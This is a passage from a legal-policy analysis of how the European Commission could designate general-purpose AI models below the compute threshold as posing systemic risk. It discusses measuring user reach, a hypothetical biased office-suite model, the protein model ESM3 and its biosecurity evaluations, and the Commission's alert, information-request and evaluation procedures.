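Röttger and colleagues contrast these risks with those of frontier capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Capability risks may be catastrophic, but experts disagree about how likely they are, and they depend more on deliberate misuse. Risks from reach are probably less severe and arise from ordinary use. Röttger and colleagues call them "almost certainly materialising right now", because people already use these models so widely. This is plausible, but the study includes no citation to a measurement of how much biased answers change people's beliefs. The Commission would need such evidence, or at least tests of the model's bias, before it could describe the size of the risk in a decision.

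Hacker and colleagues add the risk of a shared fault. If hundreds of products depend on one model, its errors appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. An applicant whom one employer's software wrongly rejects may meet the same error at every company that uses the model, but may do better at a company that uses a different one.

The study leaves out risks from AI in general, such as job losses, because the Act regulates particular models. It also leaves out models with few users in critical settings, such as hospitals or financial systems. The importance of these models depends on where people use them, which the number of users does not measure.

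### How the study would measure reach

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and programmers who send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software use another. Reading an AI-written article or having one's email sorted by an AI spam filter doesn't count as direct interaction. Without this limit, nearly every internet user would count toward the reach of every major model.

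The limit makes counting possible but fits poorly with the harm the study describes. A news site with ten editors could publish a model's biased articles to five million readers, and the model would have only ten users. Similarly, a recruiter counts as a user, but the thousands of applicants whose letters the model summarises do not.

The study proposes that each company offering a model report three monthly figures:

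- registered users of its website or app who sent the model more than a set number of requests;
- for services without registration, the number of internet (IP) addresses that did so;
- API users who sent more than the set number of requests.

The minimum number of requests would be above one, to exclude people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. Companies probably track most of this data already and can restrict it to the EU fairly easily. They could submit the figures in a spreadsheet, and the authority would add them up for each model.

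The proposal has two thresholds. A company would have to report only if it had enough users across all its models, probably thousands. Röttger and colleagues expect this to cover hundreds of companies. The authority would then treat a model's reach as relevant to systemic risk only if the model had enough users across all companies, perhaps millions. These are rough suggestions because there is hardly any public data on how many people in the EU use each model, so Röttger and colleagues recommend collecting reports for several months before setting the numbers.

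The suggested threshold of millions of people can give the opposite result to the Act's presumption. A model with 10,000 business customers, each with five employees who use it, meets the presumption, but its 50,000 users are far too few for the study's threshold. A free chatbot with five million private users and no business customers meets the study's threshold but not the presumption. The Commission cannot replace the presumption with the study's threshold, but it could use the number of people to decide how much weight to give reach.

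Röttger and colleagues use "model provider" for any company that gives users access to a model, including a cloud company that hosts someone else's model. Under the Act, the provider is generally the company that developed the model and placed it on the market. Many of the reports would therefore have to come from companies that have no duties under Chapter V, and Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require them.

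### A small model in an office suite

Suppose a software company trains a model with 4 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 4 billion × 10 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-fortieth of the compute threshold. At the price cited by Erben and colleagues, the run costs about $170,000. The model counts as general-purpose because it generates text and exceeds the 10^23 FLOP indicator. However, it performs well below even the leading models of 2023.

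The company builds the model into its office suite, which has 400,000 business customers and 30 million monthly users in the Union. The model drafts emails, summarises documents and helps managers write staff appraisals. It tends to describe men as leaders and women as helpful colleagues. If each user asks for 20 drafts a month and one in 1,000 is an appraisal, the model writes 600,000 appraisals a month with this tendency. A frontier model with the same fault and 50,000 users would write 1,000 a month.

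The argument for designating the small model runs as follows:

1. The suite has 40 times as many business customers as the presumption requires, so the Commission can presume a high impact on the internal market.
2. Under recital 110, systemic risks increase with reach as well as with capabilities.
3. The Commission accepts that reach can matter below the threshold. In the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, it expects that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding", the last being the software around a model.
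4. The developer can correct the fault for all users at once by retraining the model, whereas each employer can only check its own appraisals.
5. In the lower tier, the developer has no duty to look for the fault or to correct it. Designation would create one.

The first step depends on who the model's business users are. Here one company makes both the model and the suite, so it is natural to count the suite's customers. If the developer had licensed the model to a separate software company or phone maker, it could claim to have only one business user. Accepting that claim would make the presumption nearly useless for models inside other products. Röttger and colleagues report that the third draft of the Code of Practice took a wider view, mentioning end-users of any system that contains the model.

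### Objections and replies

The developer would first object that the model has no high-impact capabilities. This objection matters most if a court requires the Commission to satisfy the Act's definition of systemic risk as well as to show an equivalent impact. Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination can be a systemic risk under the Act, but part of their reasoning is that the most advanced models are used for more purposes and are trusted more, and that some studies find more implicit bias in larger models. Those points do not help the Commission designate a small model.

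The definition of systemic risk works oddly for small models, as false answers, often called hallucinations, illustrate. Hacker and colleagues cite an older comparison that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. If better models make fewer errors, the errors are not specific to the most advanced models. The Commission would therefore find it harder to call the harm from a less accurate model systemic, even though that model harms its users more often.

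The developer could also argue that the risk comes from the office suite rather than the model. The suite's designers decide where the model appears, what instructions it receives and whether its drafts carry a warning, and the model has many users because the suite is popular. The October 2023 plan supports this view to some extent, because its tier for widespread use applied to systems rather than models. The counterargument is that a bias in the model's parameters carries over into every product that uses it. Hacker and colleagues describe this vertical spread, from a model into the services built on it, as the kind of reach the AI Act is meant to address.

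Testing the model on its own and in several products would help to decide between these positions. If the bias appears in all of these tests, its source is the model. If it appears only in the office suite, the suite's instructions are the more likely cause, and designating the model would do little good. The case for designation is also stronger when many independent companies use the model. If all 30 million users reach it through one company's product, rules for that product could achieve as much as designation.

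Whether other EU law already covers the risk depends on the product. Software that employers use to evaluate staff can fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, although the Digital Omnibus has postponed those rules. They would not cover most of what an AI office assistant does, such as drafting letters or summarising the news. Hacker and colleagues note that many ordinary chatbot uses are outside the high-risk categories.

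The overlap with existing law is greatest for very large platforms and search engines, which must already assess risks to fundamental rights and public debate under the Digital Services Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a model embedded in one of these services meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Designating a model used only on these services would therefore add little. An office suite is not normally an online platform, because its users send documents to chosen recipients rather than to the public. A phone's operating system or virtual assistant can come under the Digital Markets Act, but that law protects competition and does not require anyone to test a model for bias.

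Perhaps the best practical objection is that the extra duties are aimed at other dangers. Red-teaming and protecting the parameters against theft mainly address frontier capabilities, and for this model they might cost more than the $170,000 training run. All four risks specified in the Code of Practice also come mainly from capabilities. The Code mentions discriminatory bias and false answers among the things providers should consider, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this ensures providers will seriously address them. Röttger and colleagues are more hopeful because the general duties to assess, document and reduce risks can apply to bias too. On their view, designation could work, but the Commission would have to tell the developer clearly that it expected tests for bias. It would also need staff who could judge those tests, and it would face more political controversy than it would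 over weapons or cyberattacks.

### Why users are hard to count

The European Commission considers a model to be on the market whether customers get it through an API, a download, a cloud service or another product. The route determines which company, if any, has the usage records.

Downloads of open weights are a poor guide to the number of users. A hosting company can download a model once and serve a million people, while an automated testing system can download the same files thousands of times. People can also pass on copies, or modify the model and publish it under a new name. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads, social media mentions and news coverage as measures because none of them shows how many people in the EU use a particular model in a given month. They also reject surveys because most people do not know which model, let alone which version, a product uses.

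The presumption about registered users is also hard to apply to open models, because someone who downloads the parameters may never register with the developer. Röttger and colleagues ignore people who run a model privately because they expect them to be too few to matter. This is reasonable for hobbyists, but a phone maker can install a model on tens of millions of devices, where it runs without sending requests to a server. The phone maker would know how many devices it had sold, but it could count active users only by collecting data from the phones.

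Resale through cloud platforms splits the records of a model's business users between companies. Amazon's Bedrock service offers Anthropic's Claude models, and Replicate offers Meta's Llama models. Suppose three platforms report 5,000, 4,000 and 3,000 business users in the Union for the same model. The total could be anywhere from 5,000, if all the customers of the two smaller platforms also use the largest, to 12,000, if no business uses more than one platform. The presumption applies from 10,000, but the reports in the study's proposal contain only totals, so the Commission could not tell whether the model had reached that number. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect, which may be right when the threshold is in the millions and the leading models far exceed it. When the count is near 10,000 businesses, the Commission would need identifiers such as company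 registration numbers to remove duplicates.

Counting API customers can instead greatly understate how many people use a model, because one customer can be an app with two million users. The study proposes that the app's operator report its own users. That works only if the operator is large enough to have to report and knows which model answered each request. Some products send easy questions to a small model and difficult ones to a larger one, and a product can change models without its users noticing.

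The Digital Markets Act addresses similar problems with counting rules, reproduced in *Annex A*. They set out how to identify active users of each kind of service and make the company responsible for the "best approximation possible". Annex XIII of the AI Act has no such rules, so a provider could challenge both the Commission's number and its method.

However, the Commission does not need an exact total to apply the presumption. If one cloud platform has records of 11,000 separate businesses in the Union using a model, the threshold is met regardless of how many others use it through other channels. Incomplete records are a greater problem when the Commission compares a model's impact with that of the most advanced models, because it needs reasonably complete figures for all of them.

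## Specialised models and the example of ESM3

The Commission can designate only a general-purpose model, because both conditions in Article 51(1) apply to "a general-purpose AI model". The capability and reach of any other model are irrelevant. If a company trained a model only to predict how poisonous a chemical is, the Commission could not designate it, even if it were the best in the world at this and very useful to a poisoner. The company would not even have the lower tier's duty to document how it trained and tested the model.

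This limit makes some sense in a law about models that other companies build on. The developer of a general model cannot foresee every product that will contain it, while the developer of a toxicity predictor knows fairly well what customers will do with it. The limit is harder to defend for models that work in a single field but can do many things there, such as the protein model ESM3.

### ESM3 and its versions

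A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao et al., 2024) describes how the US company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on the sequence, structure and function of billions of proteins. The company hid parts of this information at random, and the model learned to fill them in. Users can therefore enter what they know or want of a protein, such as part of its sequence, its shape or keywords for its function, and ESM3 proposes the rest.

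*ESM3*, from Biohub, the research organisation that now owns EvolutionaryScale, describes the best-known demonstration. The researchers gave the model a few structural details of the protein that makes some jellyfish glow green, then made and tested 96 of its designs. They used one that glowed dimly as the starting point for another 96 designs. The best of these was about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins, although only 58% of its sequence matched that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

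The ability to design proteins that do not exist in nature is valuable for medicine, but it worries biosecurity researchers because a similar tool might help someone design a harmful protein or alter a pathogen. Recital 110 of the Act lists a danger of this kind, lower barriers to weapons development, among the systemic risks.

ESM3 is a family of models, and the differences in size matter for the legal argument. The supplement to the version of the paper published in *Science* (2025) gives the number of training tokens for each, from which the usual formula gives the compute:

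| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1.4 billion | 300 billion | about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP | Download |
| Medium | 7 billion | 560 billion | about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | API |
| Large | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP (published figure) | API |

Only the large version of ESM3 exceeds the 10^23 FLOP indicator for general-purpose models, and it used about a tenth of the compute that would trigger the presumption of systemic risk. The open version used about one-fortieth of the compute specified by the indicator.

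### The argument for designating ESM3

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* examines whether the Commission could bring ESM3 into the upper tier. Its reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. ESM3 is general-purpose, because it performs many distinct tasks with proteins and can become part of many kinds of software.
2. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, so the legislature had biological risks in mind.
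3. ESM3 has high-impact capabilities. It is a leading model for protein design, and it could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier.
4. Article 51(1)(b) therefore allows the Commission to designate ESM3, even though EvolutionaryScale trained it with less than 10^25 FLOP.

The paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, mainly because of how the Commission's guidelines interpret generality. It proposes designation as the easiest short-term remedy, which would require the Commission to read the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) more broadly.

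It also makes a factual error that strengthens its case. It attributes the large version's 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, which is the open one, and so overstates the open model's compute by a factor of more than 400. As a result, it wrongly treats a model that anyone can download as exceeding the 10^23 indicator. The version with the most compute and the best results is available only through an API, and the downloadable version is much weaker. The argument has to be made for each version separately, because each had its own pre-training run and would probably need its own designation.

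### Generality within one field

The Act requires "significant generality" but does not define it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that the guidelines do not define the term either.

Recital 98 is the best support for the first step. It contains the billion-parameter mark and mentions "self-supervision at scale", which means predicting hidden parts of the data without labels from people. Every version of ESM3 fits this description. Read literally, however, the recital would also cover a large weather model trained in the same way. The guidelines' examples of models that are not general-purpose include one of weather patterns or physical systems, so the Commission evidently does not read the recital literally. Recital 99 supports the first step less well for ESM3, because its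 examples of flexible output are text, audio, images and video.

The number of tasks ESM3 performs depends on how finely one divides them. It can write new protein sequences, predict a protein's shape from its sequence, find a sequence for a desired shape and label what a protein does. Counting all of this as one task, completing a partial description of a protein, would be too coarse, because a chatbot would then also perform only one task, predicting the next word.

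The range of uses is a more natural test, but it does not clearly separate ESM3 from a weather model. Biohub mentions medicine, biological research and clean energy, and gives the example of an enzyme that breaks down plastic waste. Weather forecasts also have a wide range of uses, serving farmers, airlines and power companies. If ESM3 is general and a weather model is not, the reason must be that ESM3 performs more varied tasks, not just that it has more varied customers. There is some basis for this, because ESM3 both analyses existing proteins and designs new ones, while a weather model only predicts.

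*The Case for ESM3* suggests that the Commission could add a test of "domain generality" to its guidelines, for models that perform a wide range of distinct tasks within a specialised field. The Commission could do this alone, because the guidelines are its interpretation of the Act. The new test would also bring other scientific models into the lower tier, where some duties suit them badly. For example, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content achieve little for a model that learned mostly from public protein databases.

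### The language indicator

To meet the Commission's 10^23 indicator, a model must also be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. ESM3's developers call it a language model because it processes proteins as sequences of tokens, as a chatbot does with text. The Commission, however, had human language in mind, and chose this test on the ground that no other modality "confers such a wide range of capabilities".

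The guidelines count computer code as text, so text need not be in a language that people speak. But code can express instructions for almost any task, while a protein sequence can only describe a protein.

*The Case for ESM3* goes slightly too far in saying that the model receives no human-language input at any stage. The supplement describes a vocabulary of 68,103 keywords for protein functions, which users can enter and the model can predict. But nobody could hold a conversation or work through a problem in these keywords, so they do not help ESM3 meet the indicator.

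The European Commission calls the indicator "not an absolute rule" in its general FAQ, so it could still find that ESM3 is general-purpose even though the model does not meet the indicator and generates no language. The Commission would then have to explain why proteins are an exception to its own statement about other modalities, which the provider would quote in court.

The language test also has little to do with how dangerous a model is. If Biohub trained the large version further so that it could discuss its designs in English, the model would appear to meet the indicator, even if it designed proteins no better than before.

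It can be argued that the large version of ESM3 is general-purpose, and the Act's text does not rule this out. The Commission's published interpretation weighs against it, and the open version's low compute is a further obstacle to classifying that version as general-purpose.

### Biological sequences in Annex XIII

Under point (d) of Annex XIII, the Commission must consider "the specific type of inputs and outputs (e.g. biological sequences)". *The Case for ESM3* highlights this example, which shows that the legislature expected some candidates for designation to work with biological data.

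Annex XIII applies only to models that already meet the definition of a general-purpose model, so its example of biological sequences cannot widen that definition to include purely biological models. The example also makes sense even if ESM3 is not general-purpose. A large language model trained partly on DNA and protein sequences would be general-purpose because of its language ability, and its biological inputs would then be a reason to look at it more closely. A supporter of designation can reply that the legislature chose biological sequences as its only example of a specific type of input or output, which would be odd if the leading models of such sequences could never qualify. This is a reasonable but indirect argument for reading "generality" broadly.

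Point (d) also refers to "state of the art thresholds" for high-impact capabilities in each modality. A threshold for proteins would need a benchmark, a score that separates the most advanced models from the rest and rules for testing. The supplement shows how this might work with the prediction of protein structures. It uses a measure called LDDT, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the predicted distances between nearby atoms match the real ones. On one set of proteins, with the fastest way of running the models, the results were:

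| Model | LDDT |
|---|---|
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters (first version) | 0.777 |
| ESM3, 7 billion parameters | 0.848 |
| ESMFold, an older model built for this task | 0.861 |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 0.879 |

If the Commission set the threshold at 0.86, only the large ESM3 and the older specialised tool would meet it. Since a specialised tool would qualify, the score does not identify generality. It does not measure danger either, since accurate structures help a vaccine designer at least as much as anyone else. A threshold based on a test of abilities with a clear potential for misuse would be closer to the Act's purpose, but publishing such a test in detail could be risky.

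### Which models to compare ESM3 with

If the comparison covers everything a model can do, ESM3 falls far short of the most advanced general-purpose models, because it cannot write an email or repair software.

The mention of a threshold for each modality suggests a narrower comparison, between ESM3 and the best protein models. That comparison helps ESM3's provider only if those models are also general-purpose, because Article 3(64) refers only to advanced general-purpose models. If they are narrow, ESM3 can be compared only with general-purpose models that happen to handle proteins.

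A supporter of designation could instead compare one capability at a time. Article 3(64) does not require a model to match the most advanced models in every capability, so a model that exceeds them in protein design might qualify for that alone. The generality requirement would still exclude a chess program, however well it plays. This is the most promising argument for designating ESM3, but it depends even more on the disputed first step, which is showing that ESM3 is general enough to be a general-purpose AI model.

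The claim has weakened over time under any of these comparisons. *The Case for ESM3* relies on the developers' peer-reviewed description of ESM3 as a frontier model, which dates from 2024 and 2025. In May 2026, Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins and the complexes they form. Its researchers used it to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36% to 88% of the compact designs worked, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of the antibody-based designs. ESM3 may still be better at some tasks, but it is no longer the obvious leader in its field.

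General models can also use specialised ones as tools. In *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, Wilke (2026) discusses protein designs by Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, that outperformed those of human experts. He attributes the success mainly to ESMFold2, which Claude was instructed to use to score candidates. If testers let general models use such tools, as point (e) of the annex suggests, ESM3 has no clear lead over them even in its own field.

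The provider of a general model in the systemic-risk tier must assess what that model can do with biological tools. This assessment covers part of the risk even if the tools themselves are not designated, but it does not cover the risk from experts who run a specialised model on their own computers.

### Evidence of uplift

In biosecurity, "uplift" means how much a tool helps someone who wants to cause harm, compared with what they could do without it. *The Case for ESM3* treats uplift as proof of high-impact capabilities. The Act separates the two, because whether a model's capabilities count as high-impact depends on how they compare with those of other models. Uplift would matter most if the Commission had to prove systemic risk in addition to high-impact capabilities.

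The paper divides the path from forming an intention to releasing a biological agent into seven steps, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. It draws on a mathematical argument by Sandberg and Nelson that small improvements at several steps can add up. In a hypothetical example, if each step has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises four of those chances to 60%, the overall chance roughly doubles to 0.6^4 × 0.5^3, or about 1.6%, even though no single step has become easy.

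The calculation depends on the tool making each step easier, which the paper does not measure. The paper acknowledges that its ratings are subjective judgements based on ESM3's documentation. It also treats obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step, although these may be the hardest parts. Researchers also disagree about how much AI adds to real-world risk. The paper cites Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much, and others who expect AI to help weapons developers significantly.

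EvolutionaryScale's own tests bear on the open version, which is the one that *The Case for ESM3* assesses. Before training it, the company removed viral proteins and proteins from organisms on the US list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, 10.6 million sequences in total. It also deleted 14% of the function keywords. To measure the effect, it trained a second model with the same amount of compute and no filtering:

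| Test | Unfiltered model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect of mutations in viral proteins (rank correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Predicting the effect of mutations in other proteins (rank correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Predicting the structure of viral proteins (LDDT) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the model ordered the mutations perfectly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Filtering reduced performance on viral mutations to the level of a simple table of amino-acid substitutions that contains no information about the particular protein, but hardly affected performance on other proteins. This is good evidence that developers can remove one worrying ability without ruining the model, although the effect was much smaller in the structure test.

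Even the unfiltered model, which scored 0.28, did worse on viral mutations than EVMutation, an older statistical method that uses no deep learning. This is just as relevant to designation, because on this task a small ESM3 would have given a malicious user nothing beyond what existing software already offered.

These tests measure predictions about known proteins, not what a person could achieve with the model's help. Other people can also train an open model further on data that its developer left out. EvolutionaryScale chose the outside experts who, according to the supplement, agreed unanimously that the benefits of releasing the open version greatly outweighed the risks. The test results do not carry over to the large version, which is far more capable and was trained on the full dataset. Its main safeguard is the API, where the provider can block requests. Biohub's *A world model of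 protein biology* describes guardrails that restrict keywords and sequences linked to controlled pathogens and toxins, with wider access for researchers who request it.

Designating the open version would therefore be hard to justify on this evidence and would achieve little, since people already have copies. Designating the large version would turn voluntary controls into legal duties. The Commission would first need test results for that version, which it could compare with results for older tools and general models.

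### Availability in the EU and the transition rule

The Act applies to ESM3 only if someone has placed it on the Union market, which means making it available there for the first time. The open version has been available online since June 2024, when EvolutionaryScale released it for scientific researchers, according to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3*. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the company lists small, medium and large versions on its API, which it opened to academia and industry as a public beta in January 2025. Biohub has since moved the API to its own platform.

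If users in the EU had access from those dates, every version counts as an older model, and its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply with any duties under Chapter V. The Commission could probably designate such a model before that date, but the provider would have a good argument that it need not comply until then. A version that first became available in the EU after 2 August 2025 would get no extra time.

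The change of owner should not affect this. Biohub acquired EvolutionaryScale in November 2025, according to CNA's *Zuckerberg's philanthropic venture unveils AI world model for drug discovery*, but the models had already been on offer for months by then. A designation would now naturally be addressed to Biohub.

Biohub could also rely on Article 2(6), which excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That argument is harder to make now that the licence of the open version has changed. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* listed a licence that allowed only non-commercial use, while Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* lists the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the model for any purpose. If the model is general-purpose, however, the MIT licence probably qualifies it for the open-source exemptions in the lower tier, which the old licence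 did not.

ESMFold2 would get no extra time, because Biohub released it in May 2026. It contains ESMC 6B, a protein language model that took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*, a copy of the model's description. The Commission's counting rule includes that compute, so ESMFold2 is above the 10^23 indicator, unlike the open and medium versions of ESM3. But ESMFold2 mainly predicts structures, so it is narrower than ESM3 and harder to call general-purpose, despite being newer and having produced strong results in protein design. Biohub tested the new models for abilities open to misuse before publishing their parameters. Unless the Commission accepts generality within biology, Chapter V does not require such tests.

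## How a model is designated, and how the Commission would find it

Nobody has to report a model below the compute threshold, so the European Commission must find such a model itself, gather evidence about it and then decide whether to designate it. Its legal powers are less suited to this task than to supervising models already classified as posing systemic risk.

### Notification and rebuttal above the threshold

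Article 52 requires the provider of a model above the threshold to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Since a provider can calculate compute from its training plans, the Commission can hear of such a model months before its release.

The provider may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. If the arguments are too thin and the provider has not demonstrated its point, the Commission must reject them. Below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case, so doubt has the opposite effect:

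| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the procedure | The provider, by notifying | The Commission, alone or after an alert from its scientific panel |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The provider, to show that the model presents no systemic risks | The Commission, to show equivalent capabilities or impact |
| When the provider can argue | With the notification | Before the decision, and again from six months after it |
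| Result if the evidence is inconclusive | The model stays in the upper tier | The model stays in the lower tier |

Suppose two models perform equally, matching the best models in programming but trailing them in everything else. One took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the other 9 × 10^24. If the evidence is inconclusive for both, only the model trained with 22% more compute has the extra duties.

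### How the Commission could learn of a model

Public information is enough to suspect that some models below the threshold might qualify for designation. Chinese developers of open-weight models publish parameter counts, token counts and test results, so anyone can estimate a model's training compute and roughly how far it is from the frontier. Much less is publicly known about a model that a company builds into its own products, or offers only through an API without publishing its size or results.

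The Commission's other channels exist mainly to detect breaches of the law, and a provider of a very capable sub-threshold model breaks no rule by keeping quiet about it. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to companies that build products on someone else's model, but only for complaints about infringements of Articles 53 to 55. If a customer complained that a provider had withheld documentation, the Commission might notice that the model was unusually capable. This is unlikely with open-source models, because their providers are exempt from the lower tier's documentation duties. Complainants must also identify themselves, although the Commission promises confidentiality.

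People who work for providers, or have another professional connection to them, can report potential violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. The tool is most useful for exposing false compute figures. If a company claims 9 × 10^24 FLOP but its logs show 1.2 × 10^25, it has failed to notify the Commission, and an engineer can report this. The Commission could also act on a tip that an honestly reported model below the threshold is very good at finding software flaws, although that alone is not a violation.

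The Commission could also learn of a model indirectly, through the national market surveillance authorities that check products on sale in their own countries. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs an online guide to the Act, these authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over models when they need help with their own work. Anyone can complain to such an authority, and the institute suggests that the complaint might concern a model as well as a product, though this has yet to be confirmed in practice. A job applicant who noticed a pattern of bias in recruitment software could therefore complain and draw attention to the model behind it. This route works better for widely used models of ordinary capability than for capable models with few users.

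The AI Office also learns a lot from informal contact. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues as the Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers held in reserve. But that page is about providers of the most advanced models, most of whom have signed the Code of Practice. A company outside the upper tier has less reason to talk to the Office about dangerous capabilities.

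### The scientific panel

The scientific panel of independent experts is the only body outside the Commission to which the Act gives a formal part in designation. Its rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), cap it at 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of certain associated countries, such as Norway. Members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

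The Commission announced a full panel of 60 on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission's published list includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal for a single capability score. Members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The members' fields include capability evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of compute, so the panel could competently assess a borderline model.

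Its main instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office:

1. Any members can decide to prepare an alert on their own initiative.
2. If they need unpublished information, a rapporteur (the member who leads a task) can ask the AI Office to obtain it from the provider. At least a third of the panel, 20 of 60 members, must authorise this. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete request, and can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate.
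3. A simple majority of all members, 31 of 60, must vote for the alert.
4. The alert must contain a contact point for the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
5. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert.

The two-week limit, which the Future of Life Institute considers swift enough to make alerts particularly useful, applies only to the Office's first response. The Office can also ask for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. No rule sets a deadline for the Commission to decide on designation.

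Other details make an alert harder to produce. The Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members are not paid for work on an alert they start themselves. Only a rapporteur can ask for a provider's information, and the Commission or the panel's secretariat chooses the rapporteur, not the members. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, of whom there are normally two, may see what the provider hands over. If the alert depends on confidential test results, at least 28 of the 31 members needed for a majority would have to vote without having seen them.

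### Alerts about risk and alerts about classification

The European Commission's *Article 90* page lists two grounds for an alert: the panel suspects that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (Article 90(1)(a)), or that it meets the conditions for the upper tier in Article 51 (Article 90(1)(b)). Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert under Article 90(1)(a). It does not mention Article 90(1)(b), even though that ground concerns classification.

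If a model below the compute threshold matches the best models on general tests but has no obvious dangerous use, the panel could easily suspect that it meets Article 51 but might struggle to name a concrete risk. Read literally, Article 52(4) does not allow the Commission to designate the model in response to an alert based only on that suspicion.

The literal reading has some support. Article 92, on evaluations, also cites only Article 90(1)(a), so the wording may be deliberate. The legislature may have intended alerts about classification for models that already meet Article 51 because of their compute but whose providers have failed to notify. The Commission can deal with those models under the last sentence of Article 52(1).

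However, Article 51(1)(b) refers to a decision "following a qualified alert from the scientific panel" without limiting the alert to either ground. The European Commission's *Recital 163* page treats both grounds alike, as reasons for follow-up such as an investigation. Chapter IX also contains at least one other cross-reference that looks like a mistake. Article 91(3) cites Article 68(2) for the panel's tasks, but that paragraph sets the criteria for choosing experts. The tasks are in Article 68(3), which the implementing regulation cites.

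The wording has little practical effect because the Commission can act on its own initiative. After an alert about classification, it can adopt the panel's facts, give its own reasons and designate the model without relying on the alert as a legal basis. A careful panel would cite both grounds whenever the facts allow. The wording matters somewhat more to the dispute over whether the Commission must prove systemic risk. If only an alert about a concrete risk can lead to designation, that slightly supports the view that it must, although the Commission's power to act without any alert greatly weakens the argument.

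### Requests for information

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents it keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information needed to assess its compliance with the Act. The AI Office can first open a structured dialogue with the provider. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A provider that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine, even if it has broken no other rule.

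A company can challenge the purpose of a Commission request for information about a model below the compute threshold. Suppose the company has complied with the Act, and the Commission wants the results of its internal cyber tests only to decide whether to designate its model. The company can object that the purpose of the request is not to assess compliance.

The Commission could partly avoid the objection by asking providers how much compute they used to train a model. The duty to notify depends on that total, so checking it is plainly a question of compliance. If the total for a model close to the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro or MiMo-V2.6-Pro, turned out to exceed it, the Commission would not need to designate the model under Annex XIII. The Commission could also use providers' technical documentation, but qualifying open-source providers do not have to keep it, and several of the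 most plausible candidates for designation are open-weight models.

The panel can give the Commission a firmer basis for investigating a model. Article 91(3) lets the Commission request information that the panel needs for its tasks, which include advising on which models present systemic risk. After an alert on either ground, Article 90(2) lets the Commission use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which is wider than assessing compliance. An alert can therefore be useful even when the Commission already knows everything in it.

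### Evaluations

The same difficulty is greater with evaluations, because the Commission may need one to justify designating a model but be unable to demand it until the model is designated. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may, after consulting the board of national representatives, evaluate a model to check compliance when the answers to its requests were insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks "of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model below the threshold is not in that class until the Commission designates it.

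The Commission could argue that the phrase "model with systemic risk" includes models under suspicion. Article 90(3) uses the phrase this loosely, since it requires every alert to identify the provider of the "model with systemic risk concerned", even when the panel only suspects that the model meets Article 51. Article 92 also mentions alerts about concrete risks, and these can concern any general-purpose model. The Commission could also rely on Article 90(2) if there were an alert, but without one, a provider that refused access would have a reasonable defence.

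How much this matters depends on how the provider has released the model. The Commission can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. If the model is offered through an API, the Commission can buy access like any other customer, but it gets only the public version, with its safeguards on, and the provider may be able to watch the tests.

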